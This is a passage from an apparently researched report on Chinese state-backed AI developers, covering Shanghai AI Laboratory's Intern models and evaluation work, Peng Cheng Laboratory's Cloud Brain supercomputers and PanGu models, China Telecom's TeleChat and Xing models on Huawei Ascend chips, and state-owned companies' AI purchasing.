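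In a fairer comparison, Zou and colleagues tested Intern-S1-Pro on biology tasks against a specialist model trained on the same underlying data, though they had improved the data for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 over 21 tasks, compared with 39.2 for the specialist, and scored higher on 17 of them. It did much worse at sorting RNA into families, scoring 34.5 against 63.1. This is reasonable evidence that a large general model learns more from scientific data than a small specialist does, which was the laboratory's main argument for building one. For a scientist predicting protein stability, Intern-S1-Pro may well be more useful than GPT-5.2.

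The Artificial Analysis lists of leading open-weight models, which would provide independent scores, do not include any Intern model. The laboratory tested Intern-S1-Pro using OpenCompass, its own evaluation platform, among other software. The model's download page, InternLM's *Intern-S1-Pro*, showed 290,917 downloads in a month in mid-2026, though few people own computers that can run a trillion-parameter model.

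### Newer models on private foundations

The laboratory published at least four more models or model series in the second half of 2026. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter model that reads scientific documents, forecasts series of measurements and carries out long tasks with software tools. It also tests a cheap way of adding expertise. A separate model with 4 billion parameters learns one subject, and both models predict the next token. A small program called a router then mixes their predictions:

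p = (1 − λ) × p(main model) + λ × p(specialist)

The router sets λ between 0 and 1 for each token, so the specialist has more influence where its subject comes up. In the laboratory's tests, this raised the average biology score from 56.9 to 60.3 without changing the main model.

The laboratory also says that Intern-S2 matches Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult mathematics, according to 科学网's *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (September 2026). Google's model was already in the public rankings in May so, going by that claim, the laboratory was at least four months behind on those tests. That would be a good result for any developer outside the leading American firms.

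The same report describes Atria Dawn Preview, an agent for research and engineering that the laboratory built on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. In November the laboratory's InternLM team released Sage-Interaction, a voice model that can keep talking while another program works on a harder request. *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction* (杨, 2026) reports that the model builds on ModelBest's MiniCPM-o 4.5. The laboratory is thus improving models from two companies whose founders came through BAAI, its state-run counterpart in Beijing.

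The most ambitious of the newer models is Sage S2.1 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, which the laboratory developed with seven universities and institutes. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares it with five other models on 33 tests. Of the 15 tests the report highlights, Sage came first on four, including machine-learning experiments and spreadsheet work, and second on seven. The developers chose which tests to highlight, so the model's average performance is probably weaker. Their longer-term goal is for such models to speed up AI research and move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Private American developers share this ambition, which goes beyond modest public-service work.

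### Standards and safety tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory also helps decide how China tests language models. Since July 2023 it has led the national working group on standards for large models, together with companies such as Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, lists the laboratory among the five most promising partners for those institutes. It credits the laboratory with work in technical research, standards and international cooperation, the three areas it considers, although it found few examples of the last.

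The laboratory's SALAD-Bench tests whether a model will produce abusive text, manipulate people, or help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. FLAMES tests in Chinese how well models follow human values. The laboratory's researchers have also studied whether groups of AI agents become dangerous when they have personality traits such as narcissism. OpenCompass, which other developers use widely, includes some safety tests developed elsewhere. Zhou, the director, has spoken publicly about severe risks from AI, including loss of human control.

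According to the survey, however, the laboratory's main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs; safety is not its stated purpose. It builds models, runs a platform that scores them, and helps to write the standards. This work gives it technical knowledge that a pure regulator would struggle to acquire, but also an interest in the results. A company that dislikes its score could fairly object that the laboratory's own model is in the same test.

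### The two laboratories side by side

| | Zhejiang Lab | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2017, by the province and Zhejiang University | 2020, by the city |
| Director | Wang Jian, founder of Alibaba Cloud | Zhou Bowen, formerly of JD.com |
| People | 2,200 employees in 2023 | more than 170 named contributors to Intern-S1-Pro |
| Main work in 2026 | computing satellites and models for scientists | large science models, evaluation and standards |
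| The laboratory's own figures | 20 AI models in orbit, 99 per cent accuracy on gamma-ray bursts | all the benchmark scores given above |
| Outside evidence | newspace.im's count of 12 satellites | wide use of OpenCompass |

Both governments appointed a director from a technology company rather than a career official. The difference in the laboratories' focus seems to matter more. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released successive generations of models since 2023, and its engineers could reuse earlier software and experience each time. Zhejiang Lab began with unrelated projects and found a large common one only after six years. Staff numbers are a poor basis for comparison because most of Zhejiang Lab's 2,200 staff were presumably working on something other than language models.

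Shanghai's approach depends on private companies continuing to publish strong models, a weakness that its scores do not show. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B but not those of its largest models, the Max series. If Alibaba and Zhipu stopped publishing strong models, the laboratory would need about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP just to replace the base model of Intern-S1-Pro, nearly five times what it used to train its own largest InternLM. Any government that copied the approach could get a capable science model at a moderate price, but only while companies kept releasing the base models, which are the expensive part.

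## Training records of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen

The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. Its director, Gao Wen, built it around a series of supercomputers called Cloud Brain. The laboratory trained a 201-billion-parameter language model from scratch on its own computer, using Chinese chips, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory now starts from models that private companies have published. Peng Cheng's record should therefore be a good test of whether a state can win in AI by building its own supercomputers.

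### Three generations of Cloud Brain

The first Cloud Brain ran mainly on Nvidia GPUs. For the second, the laboratory turned to Huawei, which had just released its Ascend 910 chip. Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* gives a speed of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ operations a second, for the first phase, launched in late 2019. The partners planned to reach 1,000 petaflops a year later.

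By mid-2021 the machine had 4,096 Ascend chips, according to Gao, in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, the slides of a talk. Each chip performs up to 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the peak speed was

4,096 × 2.56 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

which met the target.

Cloud Brain II also did well in MLPerf, a benchmark in which every entrant trains the same model to the same accuracy. With 1,024 chips, it trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 for the same number of Nvidia A100s. The A100's rated speed is 22 per cent higher, but it finished only 11 per cent sooner, so the laboratory's engineers were using a new chip efficiently. Gao also reported first place on a language task with 256 chips, in 2.69 minutes against Nvidia's 3.36, but he took the Nvidia time from the previous round of the benchmark, which weakens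 the comparison.

Gao announced Cloud Brain III in November 2023. According to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023), it was to use Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, reach up to 16,000 petaflops and "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. The claim was plausible if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, because that performance would equal about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the largest machine that Pilz and colleagues found for June 2023 was equivalent to 14,600.

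Cloud Brain III took too long to build for that. In June 2026, it came first in the IO500, a ranking of how fast supercomputers read and write data (财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026)). The laboratory did not begin trial operation of the first 10,000 petaflops until October, when the rest was still under construction (睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026)). By then, Amazon's site in Indiana had about 80 times as much computing power. Cloud Brain III may not be the largest machine in Shenzhen. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* describes a separate system, also built with Chinese chips, that started up in March 2026.

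At the price per petaflop of the American supercomputer Frontier, 16,000 petaflops would cost roughly $670 million. The true cost could be quite different, because the laboratory bought Huawei chips rather than AMD chips like Frontier's, and bought them several years later.

### PanGu-α

The laboratory's first large language model was a joint project with Huawei. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described the model in April 2021, about five weeks before BAAI announced WuDao 2.0. It had 207 billion parameters and used all of them on every token, so it was much larger in practice than a comparison with WuDao's parameter count would suggest.

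The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text, most of it from the web, and kept 1.1 terabytes. Their software threw out web pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60 per cent Chinese, removed advertisements and duplicates, and dropped any document that contained more than three of 724 "sensitive words".

The harder problem was fitting the model onto the chips. Storing it took about 750 gigabytes, and training it took several times more, while a single chip had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The engineers therefore split the work in three ways:

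- They cut the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers. Each stage passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line.
- Within a stage, they cut the large tables of parameters into 8 slices, one to a chip.
- They ran 16 copies of the whole arrangement on different text, and combined what the copies had learned after each step.

The training run used 2,048 chips (16 × 8 × 16), arranged according to how much data they exchanged. Chips that held slices of the same layer exchanged data constantly, so they sat in the same server, where connections are fastest. The model's stages ran across servers in one rack, and the copies of the model, which communicated least, occupied different racks. Huawei's MindSpore software worked out much of the necessary communication automatically, and Huawei released this part of MindSpore for anyone to use.

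Midway through the training, the team cut the number of chips to 1,024 to free the others for different experiments. The model's error was still falling when they stopped, and Zeng and colleagues call the model "still under-trained". How much computation it received is uncertain. Their training schedule implies about 410 billion tokens, but their listed sources add up to 259 billion, and the number of times they report using each source does not explain the difference.

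The evidence for the quality of the 207-billion-parameter model is thin. It had a perplexity of 15.6 on a sample of web text, meaning that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 15.6 equally likely tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 17.7, so the extra size helped. But Zeng and colleagues ran the standard language tests only on the two smaller versions. Gao compared the smallest, with 2.6 billion parameters, with a model of the same size that he credits to BAAI. When given a few examples of each task, PanGu did better on 13 of 16 tests. Both of these small models came from state-run laboratories, so the results don't show how the largest PanGu model compared with GPT-3.

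Outsiders could not easily check the laboratory's training record. According to Gao's slides, the laboratory released all of PanGu's code, model and data, and *鹏程·盘古* (2022), an article by members of the same team, calls the 200-billion-parameter model fully open-source. But *Psy-LLM* (2023), which describes a psychological support system that uses PanGu, lists four sizes of the model, the largest of them not open-source.

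### PengCheng.Mind 200B

In 2023 the laboratory trained a successor, PengCheng.Mind, without Huawei's name on it. Peng Cheng Laboratory gives its size as 201.1 billion parameters and its training text, at that point, as 1 trillion tokens. With the rule of six operations per parameter and token, the training compute was

C ≈ 6 × (201.1 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The number of chips follows from the way the engineers divided the work. They used 18 stages, 4 slices per layer and 48 copies:

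48 × 4 × 18 = 3,456 chips.

A fourth published number, 16, refers to how the copies share some of the working data, which saves memory but does not add to the number of chips. The laboratory also says it saved the model during training in 3,456 pieces, which is consistent with one piece per chip. The run therefore occupied 84 per cent of a machine the size of Cloud Brain II, a far larger share than PanGu-α ever used.

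The laboratory does not give the training time, but it can be estimated. The chips were Ascend 910As, for which *PanGu-π* (2023), a paper on a later Huawei model, gives the same peak speed as Gao's slides. If the chips reached 40 per cent of that speed in practice, the run took

1.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3,456 × 2.56 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 39 days. At 20 per cent, which is plausible for a young chip with young software, it took 79 days. Breakdowns and restarts would add to either figure. Peng Cheng Laboratory later extended the training to 1.5 trillion tokens, which raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the estimates to 59 and 118 days.

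### Five tokens per parameter

At 1 trillion tokens, PengCheng.Mind had been trained on about five tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for DeepMind's Chinchilla. With the same computation, the laboratory could have matched Chinchilla's ratio by training a model half the size, with 100 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens.

The researchers behind Chinchilla also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error L:

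L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. For PengCheng.Mind they are 0.06 and 0.18, so the shortage of text caused about three times as much error as the limited number of parameters. The total is 1.93, compared with 1.91 for the smaller model trained on more text. Other researchers have disputed the exact constants, and DeepMind fitted them to mostly English text, but the gap is small enough that the ratio alone would not have made PengCheng.Mind a bad model.

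PengCheng.Mind's low ratio of training tokens to parameters made it inefficient to use. The computation needed for each token of an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so PengCheng.Mind would need about twice as much as the 100-billion-parameter alternative and give slightly worse results. For this reason, private developers were training on well over 20 tokens per parameter by 2023. *PanGu-π* describes models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and a training set of about 1.6 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 tokens per parameter for the larger model.

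### Private models of the same year

Several private developers published the size and token counts of their 2023 models, so the same formula applies. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PengCheng.Mind 200B | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 201 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
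| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen-72B | Alibaba | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | unpublished | unpublished | about 21 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In 2023, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a provincial laboratory, trained a model on Chinese chips with about as much computation as Alibaba used, and more than Meta used for the year's most popular open-weight model. All three used far less than OpenAI. By training compute alone, the laboratory was one of the leading developers of open models.

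### Who used PengCheng.Mind

The similarity ends after training. Peng Cheng Laboratory's main page for the model describes its structure and how to run it, but gives no test scores. Anyone who wanted to try the advanced version had to fill in an application form. Running it took 16 Ascend chips and adapting it to a new task took 144, which few universities or start-ups had. Llama 2 70B fits on two Nvidia GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and thousands of people adapted it.

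The laboratory hoped that PengCheng.Mind would become a "seed application" and draw companies and researchers to its shared computers. No well-known product or later model appears to have come from it. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model that the laboratory developed with Tsinghua University. It has 2 billion parameters, and its design is based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B instead of PengCheng.Mind. Its model card, *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B*, gives 2.2 trillion training tokens, more than 1,000 for each parameter. The training took less than 3 per cent of the computation used for PengCheng.Mind.

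This smaller model has a clearer purpose, because the team released its weights, data and code so that researchers with little money can study how training works. Luo and colleagues report that it is competitive with other fully open models of its size. To compare training datasets with little compute, they sort each dataset by quality score, train a small model on slices from different points in the ranking, and see which slices help with which tasks. They found that some texts with higher quality scores made the model worse at common-sense questions, a finding that university groups can use without owning a supercomputer.

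### China Computing Net

Cloud Brain was also meant to anchor China Computing Net, which the laboratory leads with Huawei's help. The network would join AI computing centres and supercomputers across the country and allot their capacity. A user would submit a job without needing to know where it would run, and the network would find suitable free chips and charge for the time. "In a few years, computing power will be like today's electricity," Gao said. According to MERICS, the network is part of a national programme that the government's planning commission launched in 2021 and wanted running by 2025.

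In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, summarised by the investment platform Webull, he described a much longer wait, with the work divided into three stages. The first is to gather the country's computing resources into one database, updated in real time, for the National Data Administration. He said 70 per cent of them were already in it. In the second, which he expected to take about five years, closed groups such as a set of manufacturers would share capacity. The general public would get access in the third, perhaps in ten or twenty years. The headline of 人民日报海外版's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) puts the monitored share in September at just over 60 per cent, though it may count different things.

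A list of computing centres helps planners and could discourage cities from building more than they need. MERICS quotes the head of the National Data Administration warning local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. But the list does not oblige owners of busy centres to accept outside users. Participants at the Shanghai forum, which the laboratory helped to organise, agreed that computing power should be as accessible and affordable as the power grid (China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026)), an aim Gao had several years earlier.

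Computing power is less uniform than electricity. Software written for Ascend chips has to be adapted to run on Nvidia's, and moving a large dataset can take longer than processing it. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that matching different jobs to the right computing and storage is a very complex optimisation problem. Fang Lei, whose company sells computing power, argued in the same newspaper that customers should combine suppliers themselves, since they care most about the cost. He thought the state should provide the fast connections and leave the rest to the market. He said the annual rent for such a connection had fallen from more than a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000.

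Joining distant centres for a single training run is even harder. In each training step, the copies of PengCheng.Mind processed 3,072 passages of 4,096 tokens, which took about 43 seconds at 40 per cent of peak speed. After every step, the copies had to combine their updates to 201 billion parameters, or about 400 gigabytes of data at two bytes each. If half the copies had been in another city, sending that data over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would have taken 32 seconds. Engineers can compress the data, send it less often, or overlap the transfer with other work, but a network of many medium-sized centres is still a poor substitute for one large centre. Such a network is much better suited to small jobs and running finished models.

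The national supercomputing internet, another state-backed network, started up a node with 100,000 Chinese accelerators on 9 July 2026, and the node was full within a week. 科学网's *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* (2026) reports more than 1.4 million registered users on the platform. The platform is less ambitious than a universal grid, because it offers capacity on particular machines through one website. The demand suggests that researchers and companies want cheap computing now, and that a single big machine with a simple application process may serve them better than a perfect national network in 2040.

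### What Huawei and others got

Huawei probably gained more from Cloud Brain than anyone else. In 2019 a Chinese company that wanted to train large models could still buy Nvidia chips, with software that thousands of engineers had already debugged, so it had little reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips. The laboratory gave Huawei a first very large customer for Ascend and a place to find out what went wrong when thousands of the chips ran together.

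The Ascend 910A chip supports fast training only in FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold numbers above about 65,500 or very close to zero. When Luo and colleagues trained a trial model on these chips, some of its internal values passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens and kept growing. The training software normally multiplies the tiny corrections to the model's parameters by a large factor so that FP16 can represent them. As the internal values approached the upper limit, the software reduced this factor, and many corrections became too small to represent. Training then became inaccurate and sometimes failed.

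They solved the problem by changing the model. One remedy, soft-capping, replaces a value x with

cap × tanh(x ÷ cap),

which leaves small values almost unchanged and never lets a large one exceed the cap. Another rescales the data both before and after each block of the model. Newer chips avoid most of this trouble with a 16-bit format that covers a wider range. The laboratory was still training on the 910A in 2025, six years after Huawei launched it, so its researchers had to work around old hardware. What they learned helps anyone else who owns the same chips, but it would be of little interest to a developer who can buy better ones.

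The laboratory also offered its partners other services. It worked with Baidu to develop a method for training models jointly in the cloud, according to MERICS. Gao describes a system in which a hospital or city department could let outsiders use its records without seeing them. Developers test their program on sample data and send it to the laboratory, which runs it on the real records and releases results only after review. The laboratory also organised developers to convert more than 70 models to MindSpore, over 60 per cent of the converted models in Huawei's public collection. A new chip needs such conversions because customers want it to run the models they already use.

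Some of the community figures are less impressive than they look. Gao's slides list 26,000 projects and 160,000 file downloads for the laboratory's code-sharing site, an average of about six per project. Most of the projects appear to be copies of code from elsewhere.

Huawei continued developing PanGu models without the laboratory. In October 2025, after Pangu Ultra, it released a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token (Huawei's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025)). The PanGu name, first used for a joint project, is now in practice the name of a private company's product line.

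### A failed competitor or a successful test bed

Peng Cheng Laboratory has failed as a competitor to private developers. It had one of China's largest AI computers two years before ChatGPT came out, and used it to train two models with more than 200 billion parameters. Neither has any visible influence on the models people use in 2026. A shortage of chips does not fully explain this. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, Cloud Brain II could have done the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 in about three months. The laboratory apparently lacked a team like DeepSeek's, which kept improving one series of models and could use most of its computing power for that work. The laboratory had also promised Cloud Brain to outside researchers, competitions and companies. PanGu-α lost half its chips partway through training, a decision that a company whose future depended on the model would be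 unlikely to make.

On 8 July 2026 the Chinese government gave the Cloud Brain project a first prize in the national awards for scientific and technological progress, which the laboratory shared with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others. *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026), an article in the local newspaper 深圳特区报, credits the project with leading the construction of 25 AI computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan. It also reports that companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile have built more than ten clusters of 10,000 Ascend chips, that shipments of the chips have passed one million, and that the technology supports over half of China's large models.

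These are the winners' own claims, and the last one counts models without measuring their quality. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips. Many of the sales would have happened anyway, because American export controls left Chinese buyers with few alternatives after 2022, and Huawei is rich enough to have built a large test cluster itself. Still, the government had ordered a 1,000-petaflop Ascend machine about three years before those controls. Companies that had to switch later, including China Telecom, could buy a system that somebody else had already used for models of the size they wanted. The laboratory may have made this possible a year or two sooner, which would be valuable to China even if nobody used PengCheng.Mind.

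The second judgement seems closer to the truth, but it offers limited encouragement to Americans who want a public laboratory. The United States already has the world's leading designer of AI chips and does not need a state customer to get one started. The laboratory's large public computer, bought early and run competently, did not by itself lead to a model that people wanted to use, and that result is more relevant to a government in the American position.

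## State-owned companies as developers and buyers of language models

Among state-owned companies, China Telecom has probably gone furthest in training its own language models. It published its latest large model, Xing4.1-Preview, in November 2026. That month, company records showed it had bought a small stake in DeepSeek, whose models it had offered to cloud customers since early 2025. Other Chinese state companies also build their own models and buy from private developers.

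### From TeleChat to Xing 4

China Telecom published the first TeleChat model in early 2024. TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 followed, with up to 115 billion parameters, all of them used for every token. At the end of 2025 the company switched to mixture-of-experts models. *TRAINING REPORT OF TELECHAT3-MOE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them, with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and reports training a trillion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips.

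The flagship of the public release was much smaller. According to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*, it had 105 billion parameters, used 4.7 billion of them for each token, and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

China Telecom's new flagship model took about a sixteenth of the computation used to train its predecessor, TeleChat2.5-115B. This comparison does not depend on what the company did with its trillion-parameter model.

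Much of the work on TeleChat3 went into making sure that Ascend chips computed correctly. Before one run on thousands of chips, Liu and colleagues found that the same model learned differently on two kinds of hardware. Its first predictions matched, but the results diverged once the software began updating the parameters. They compared the intermediate values and found that one software framework was inconsistently applying weight decay, a routine that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Companies that stay with Nvidia's well-tested software seldom have to look for such faults.

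*TELECHAT TO XING4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next series. The main model has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them for each token and accepts up to a million tokens of text at once. China Telecom pretrained it on 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C cards. The engineers had limited the model to 300 billion parameters in total and 20 billion per token because they wanted it to work as an agent. An agent may call the model many times in a row, so small delays add up.

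In September, China Telecom first released the weights of a related 29-billion-parameter model. The larger model's weights are now also public under the name Xing4.1-Preview, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026) reports that the model formally launched on 4 December. Hu and colleagues do not give the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot estimate the training compute. They say the company is now training trillion-parameter models in the same series.

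### Two problems with the Ascend chips

The 910C chip is fast at multiplying large tables of numbers but relatively slow at the smaller calculations in between and at fetching data from memory. Every layer of a model requires all three, so a model with many thin layers leaves more of the chip's multiplication capacity unused than one with fewer, wider layers.

Hu and colleagues compared two model designs, one with 60 layers and experts 1,536 numbers wide, the other with 45 layers and experts 2,048 numbers wide. The two designs have almost the same number of parameters in their experts, because 60 × 1,536 and 45 × 2,048 both equal 92,160. They chose the wider design because it trained about 10 per cent faster. They say this design preserves the model's quality, but publish no test of this.

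The other problem was idle chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory's engineers had cut the layers of PanGu-α into stages that worked like an assembly line. At the start of each training step the later stages have nothing to do yet, and at the end the same happens to the earlier ones. With p stages and a batch of text divided into m portions, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

Four stages and eight portions give 3 ÷ 11, so the chips would be idle 27 per cent of the time.

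China Telecom's engineers got rid of the stages. Each chip in a group stores a slice of every layer. Just before computing a layer, the chips collect the missing slices from one another, then discard them afterwards. This takes constant communication, so it happens only within a SuperPoD, Huawei's name for a large group of chips with very fast links. Every SuperPoD has a complete copy of the model, and only the corrections to the parameters travel over the slower links between SuperPoDs.

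In a test on 1,024 chips, this cut the time for one training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. A better-organised assembly line had already cut it to 34.2 seconds, so the fairer figure for the improvement is 7 per cent. Two further changes reduced the time to 24.5 seconds.

Some faults have little effect on small clusters. Background programs on the servers' ordinary processors sometimes delayed the instructions to the Ascend chips. Separating these programs from the training work raised the speed by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 chips, but by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192. A laboratory can learn this only by running a very large cluster, so China Telecom helps later Ascend customers by publishing it.

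### Designs from DeepSeek and Zhipu

The model's way of handling long texts comes from private companies. When a language model reads a document, each layer compares every token with earlier ones to find those that matter. This process, attention, requires the model to keep a record of the earlier tokens, and the record grows with the document. China Telecom used three methods to reduce the work:

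- Latent attention, which DeepSeek published in 2024, stores a compressed version of the record.
- Sparse attention, which DeepSeek published in 2025, adds a cheap scoring program called an indexer. It picks the most relevant earlier tokens, and the full comparison then covers only those.
- Index sharing, which Hu and colleagues credit to Z.ai, the name that Zhipu uses abroad, lets several layers reuse the same picks.

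Hu and colleagues simulated the effect on a text of 256,000 tokens. The model read a prompt 2.67 times as fast with sparse attention as with latent attention alone, and 4.68 times as fast when index sharing was added. The gains in writing the answer were much smaller, at 18 per cent with sparse attention and 27 per cent with index sharing added. The researchers warn that a real service may do worse than the simulation. Their abstract cites the 4.68 figure, but it applies to a later version because the published preview does not yet share indices.

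The engineers also took from DeepSeek the technique of training a model to predict several tokens ahead. Private developers copy one another too. Zhipu's index sharing, for example, improves on DeepSeek's sparse attention. Borrowing alone doesn't make China Telecom a weak developer, but its own contributions in this series are mostly ways of making other developers' designs run well on Huawei's chips.

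Still, China Telecom depends less on private developers than Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds on their finished models. China Telecom trains its own parameters and borrows only published ideas. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, China Telecom could continue with what it has, though it would lose a source of new designs.

### Speed without scores

Hu and colleagues measure speed and memory use, and they check that their faster software gives nearly the same training error as the original. They give no scores for mathematics, programming or any other ability. Their report therefore shows that a state-owned company can run a very large training job on Chinese chips, but not that the resulting model performs well.

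The report may omit detailed scores simply because it is about engineering, as is Liu and colleagues' report on TeleChat3. RCR Wireless noted at the time that China Telecom claimed to approach "advanced international levels" but that no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude had surfaced. However, the company published detailed scores for T1 in 2025, and developers with excellent results usually report them.

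SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests language models, ranked Xing4.1-Preview third for programming and joint third for agent tasks in November 2026, according to 量子位. China Telecom cites the same results in its launch announcement, which DoNews carried under the title *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*.

In the agent ranking, Xing scored 96.2 and the leader 96.6, so the test was probably too easy to separate the best models. In programming, Xing scored 73.3, a clear ten points ahead of the fourth-placed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, but DeepSeek designed that model to be cheap. Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, puts the cost of running V4-Flash at less than a tenth of that of comparable models.

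Even so, this is the best sign so far that a state-owned company can compete with private Chinese developers. China Telecom did not appear in Artificial Analysis's lists of leading open-weight models, but its Xing4.1-Preview is only weeks old. Anyone can now download the weights, so other testers can check whether the model belongs on those lists.

### China Mobile's Jiutian

China Mobile, a larger state-owned telephone company, has put less emphasis on building one big model. Its Jiutian team has worked on AI for telecommunications since about 2013 and developed a general language model in 2023. In July 2025 the company turned the team into a subsidiary, China Mobile Jiutian Artificial Intelligence Technology, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025).

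A separate company may find it easier to pay market salaries because the government's pay rules are looser for market-oriented subsidiaries, at least in finance. There is no public evidence that Jiutian was set up for that purpose.

On the same day, China Mobile opened AI Huanxin, a platform where companies and universities can find models, data and computing power. It started with 274 open-source models, 10 proprietary ones and more than 2,000 Chinese accelerators from the three state telephone companies. China Telecom used four times as many accelerators for the large Xing model alone. AI Huanxin may be useful for trying out and adapting models, but 2,000 chips is a small number for training a frontier model. China Mobile seems to have chosen to distribute other developers' models alongside its own, which suits a company whose main business is running networks.

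### Huawei's openPangu on the same chips

Huawei is privately owned and uses the same family of chips, so its openPangu models offer a comparison. It released a 718-billion-parameter model in October 2025, about two months before TeleChat3. RCR Wireless wrongly calls TeleChat3 the first large mixture-of-experts model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Xing4.1-Preview came 13 months after Huawei's model and has less than half as many parameters, both in total and active.

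| Model | Owner of the developer | Published | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu-Ultra-MoE | private | October 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion |
| TeleChat3-105B | state | around the end of 2025 | 105 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Xing4.1-Preview | state | November 2026 | 285 billion | 17 billion |

Huawei released a large model first, as one would expect from the company that designed the chips, though the Xing model was deliberately smaller. China Telecom's report includes no scores, so readers cannot use it to judge which company trains better models.

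Neither developer is fully independent of Huawei. Huawei employed 17 of the 54 people who wrote the TeleChat3 report, and the Xing team also worked with Huawei and with the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen. China Telecom's technical success is therefore partly Huawei's. Huawei gets a customer that tests its chips on 8,192-card jobs, much as it did with Peng Cheng Laboratory, and China Telecom gets help from people who know the hardware. Access to Huawei's engineers probably matters more for work on these chips than who owns the developer.

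### State companies as customers

Most state-owned companies buy AI rather than train it from scratch. *State-owned companies lead adoption of AI* (2025), by the China consultancy Sinolytics, counts 931 AI procurement projects by state-owned companies in 2024, up from 92 in 2023. The 551 projects with a published price totalled 3.22 billion yuan (about $450 million), which Sinolytics estimates was roughly half of the whole market.

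The number of projects grew tenfold but their disclosed value only fourfold, from 789 million yuan. In 2024 the average project with a known price was worth

3.22 billion ÷ 551 ≈ 5.8 million yuan,

or about $800,000. That can pay for adapting a model, connecting it to a company's files and training the staff. It would not pay for developing a competitive general model from the beginning.

Sinolytics also reports a survey of 97 state-owned companies. Thirty-six per cent had a team dedicated to language models, and 24 per cent had launched a model of their own or one developed with a partner. The second figure is weak evidence of how many can train a model, because it includes joint projects and a firm may well describe a modified open-weight model as its own.

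The companies mostly wanted help with ordinary office work. Seventy-two per cent prioritised assistants that answer questions from company documents and 64 per cent prioritised data analysis, while 39 per cent wanted coding assistants. A model some months behind the frontier may be adequate for such jobs, and the quality of a company's own data may matter more than the choice of model.

Private developers won much of the state-owned companies' business. Sinolytics reports that the start-ups Zhipu and Zhongguancun Kejin won many contracts from centrally owned companies. State demand helps private AI companies grow, much as local governments' subsidies do.

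### State companies and DeepSeek's models

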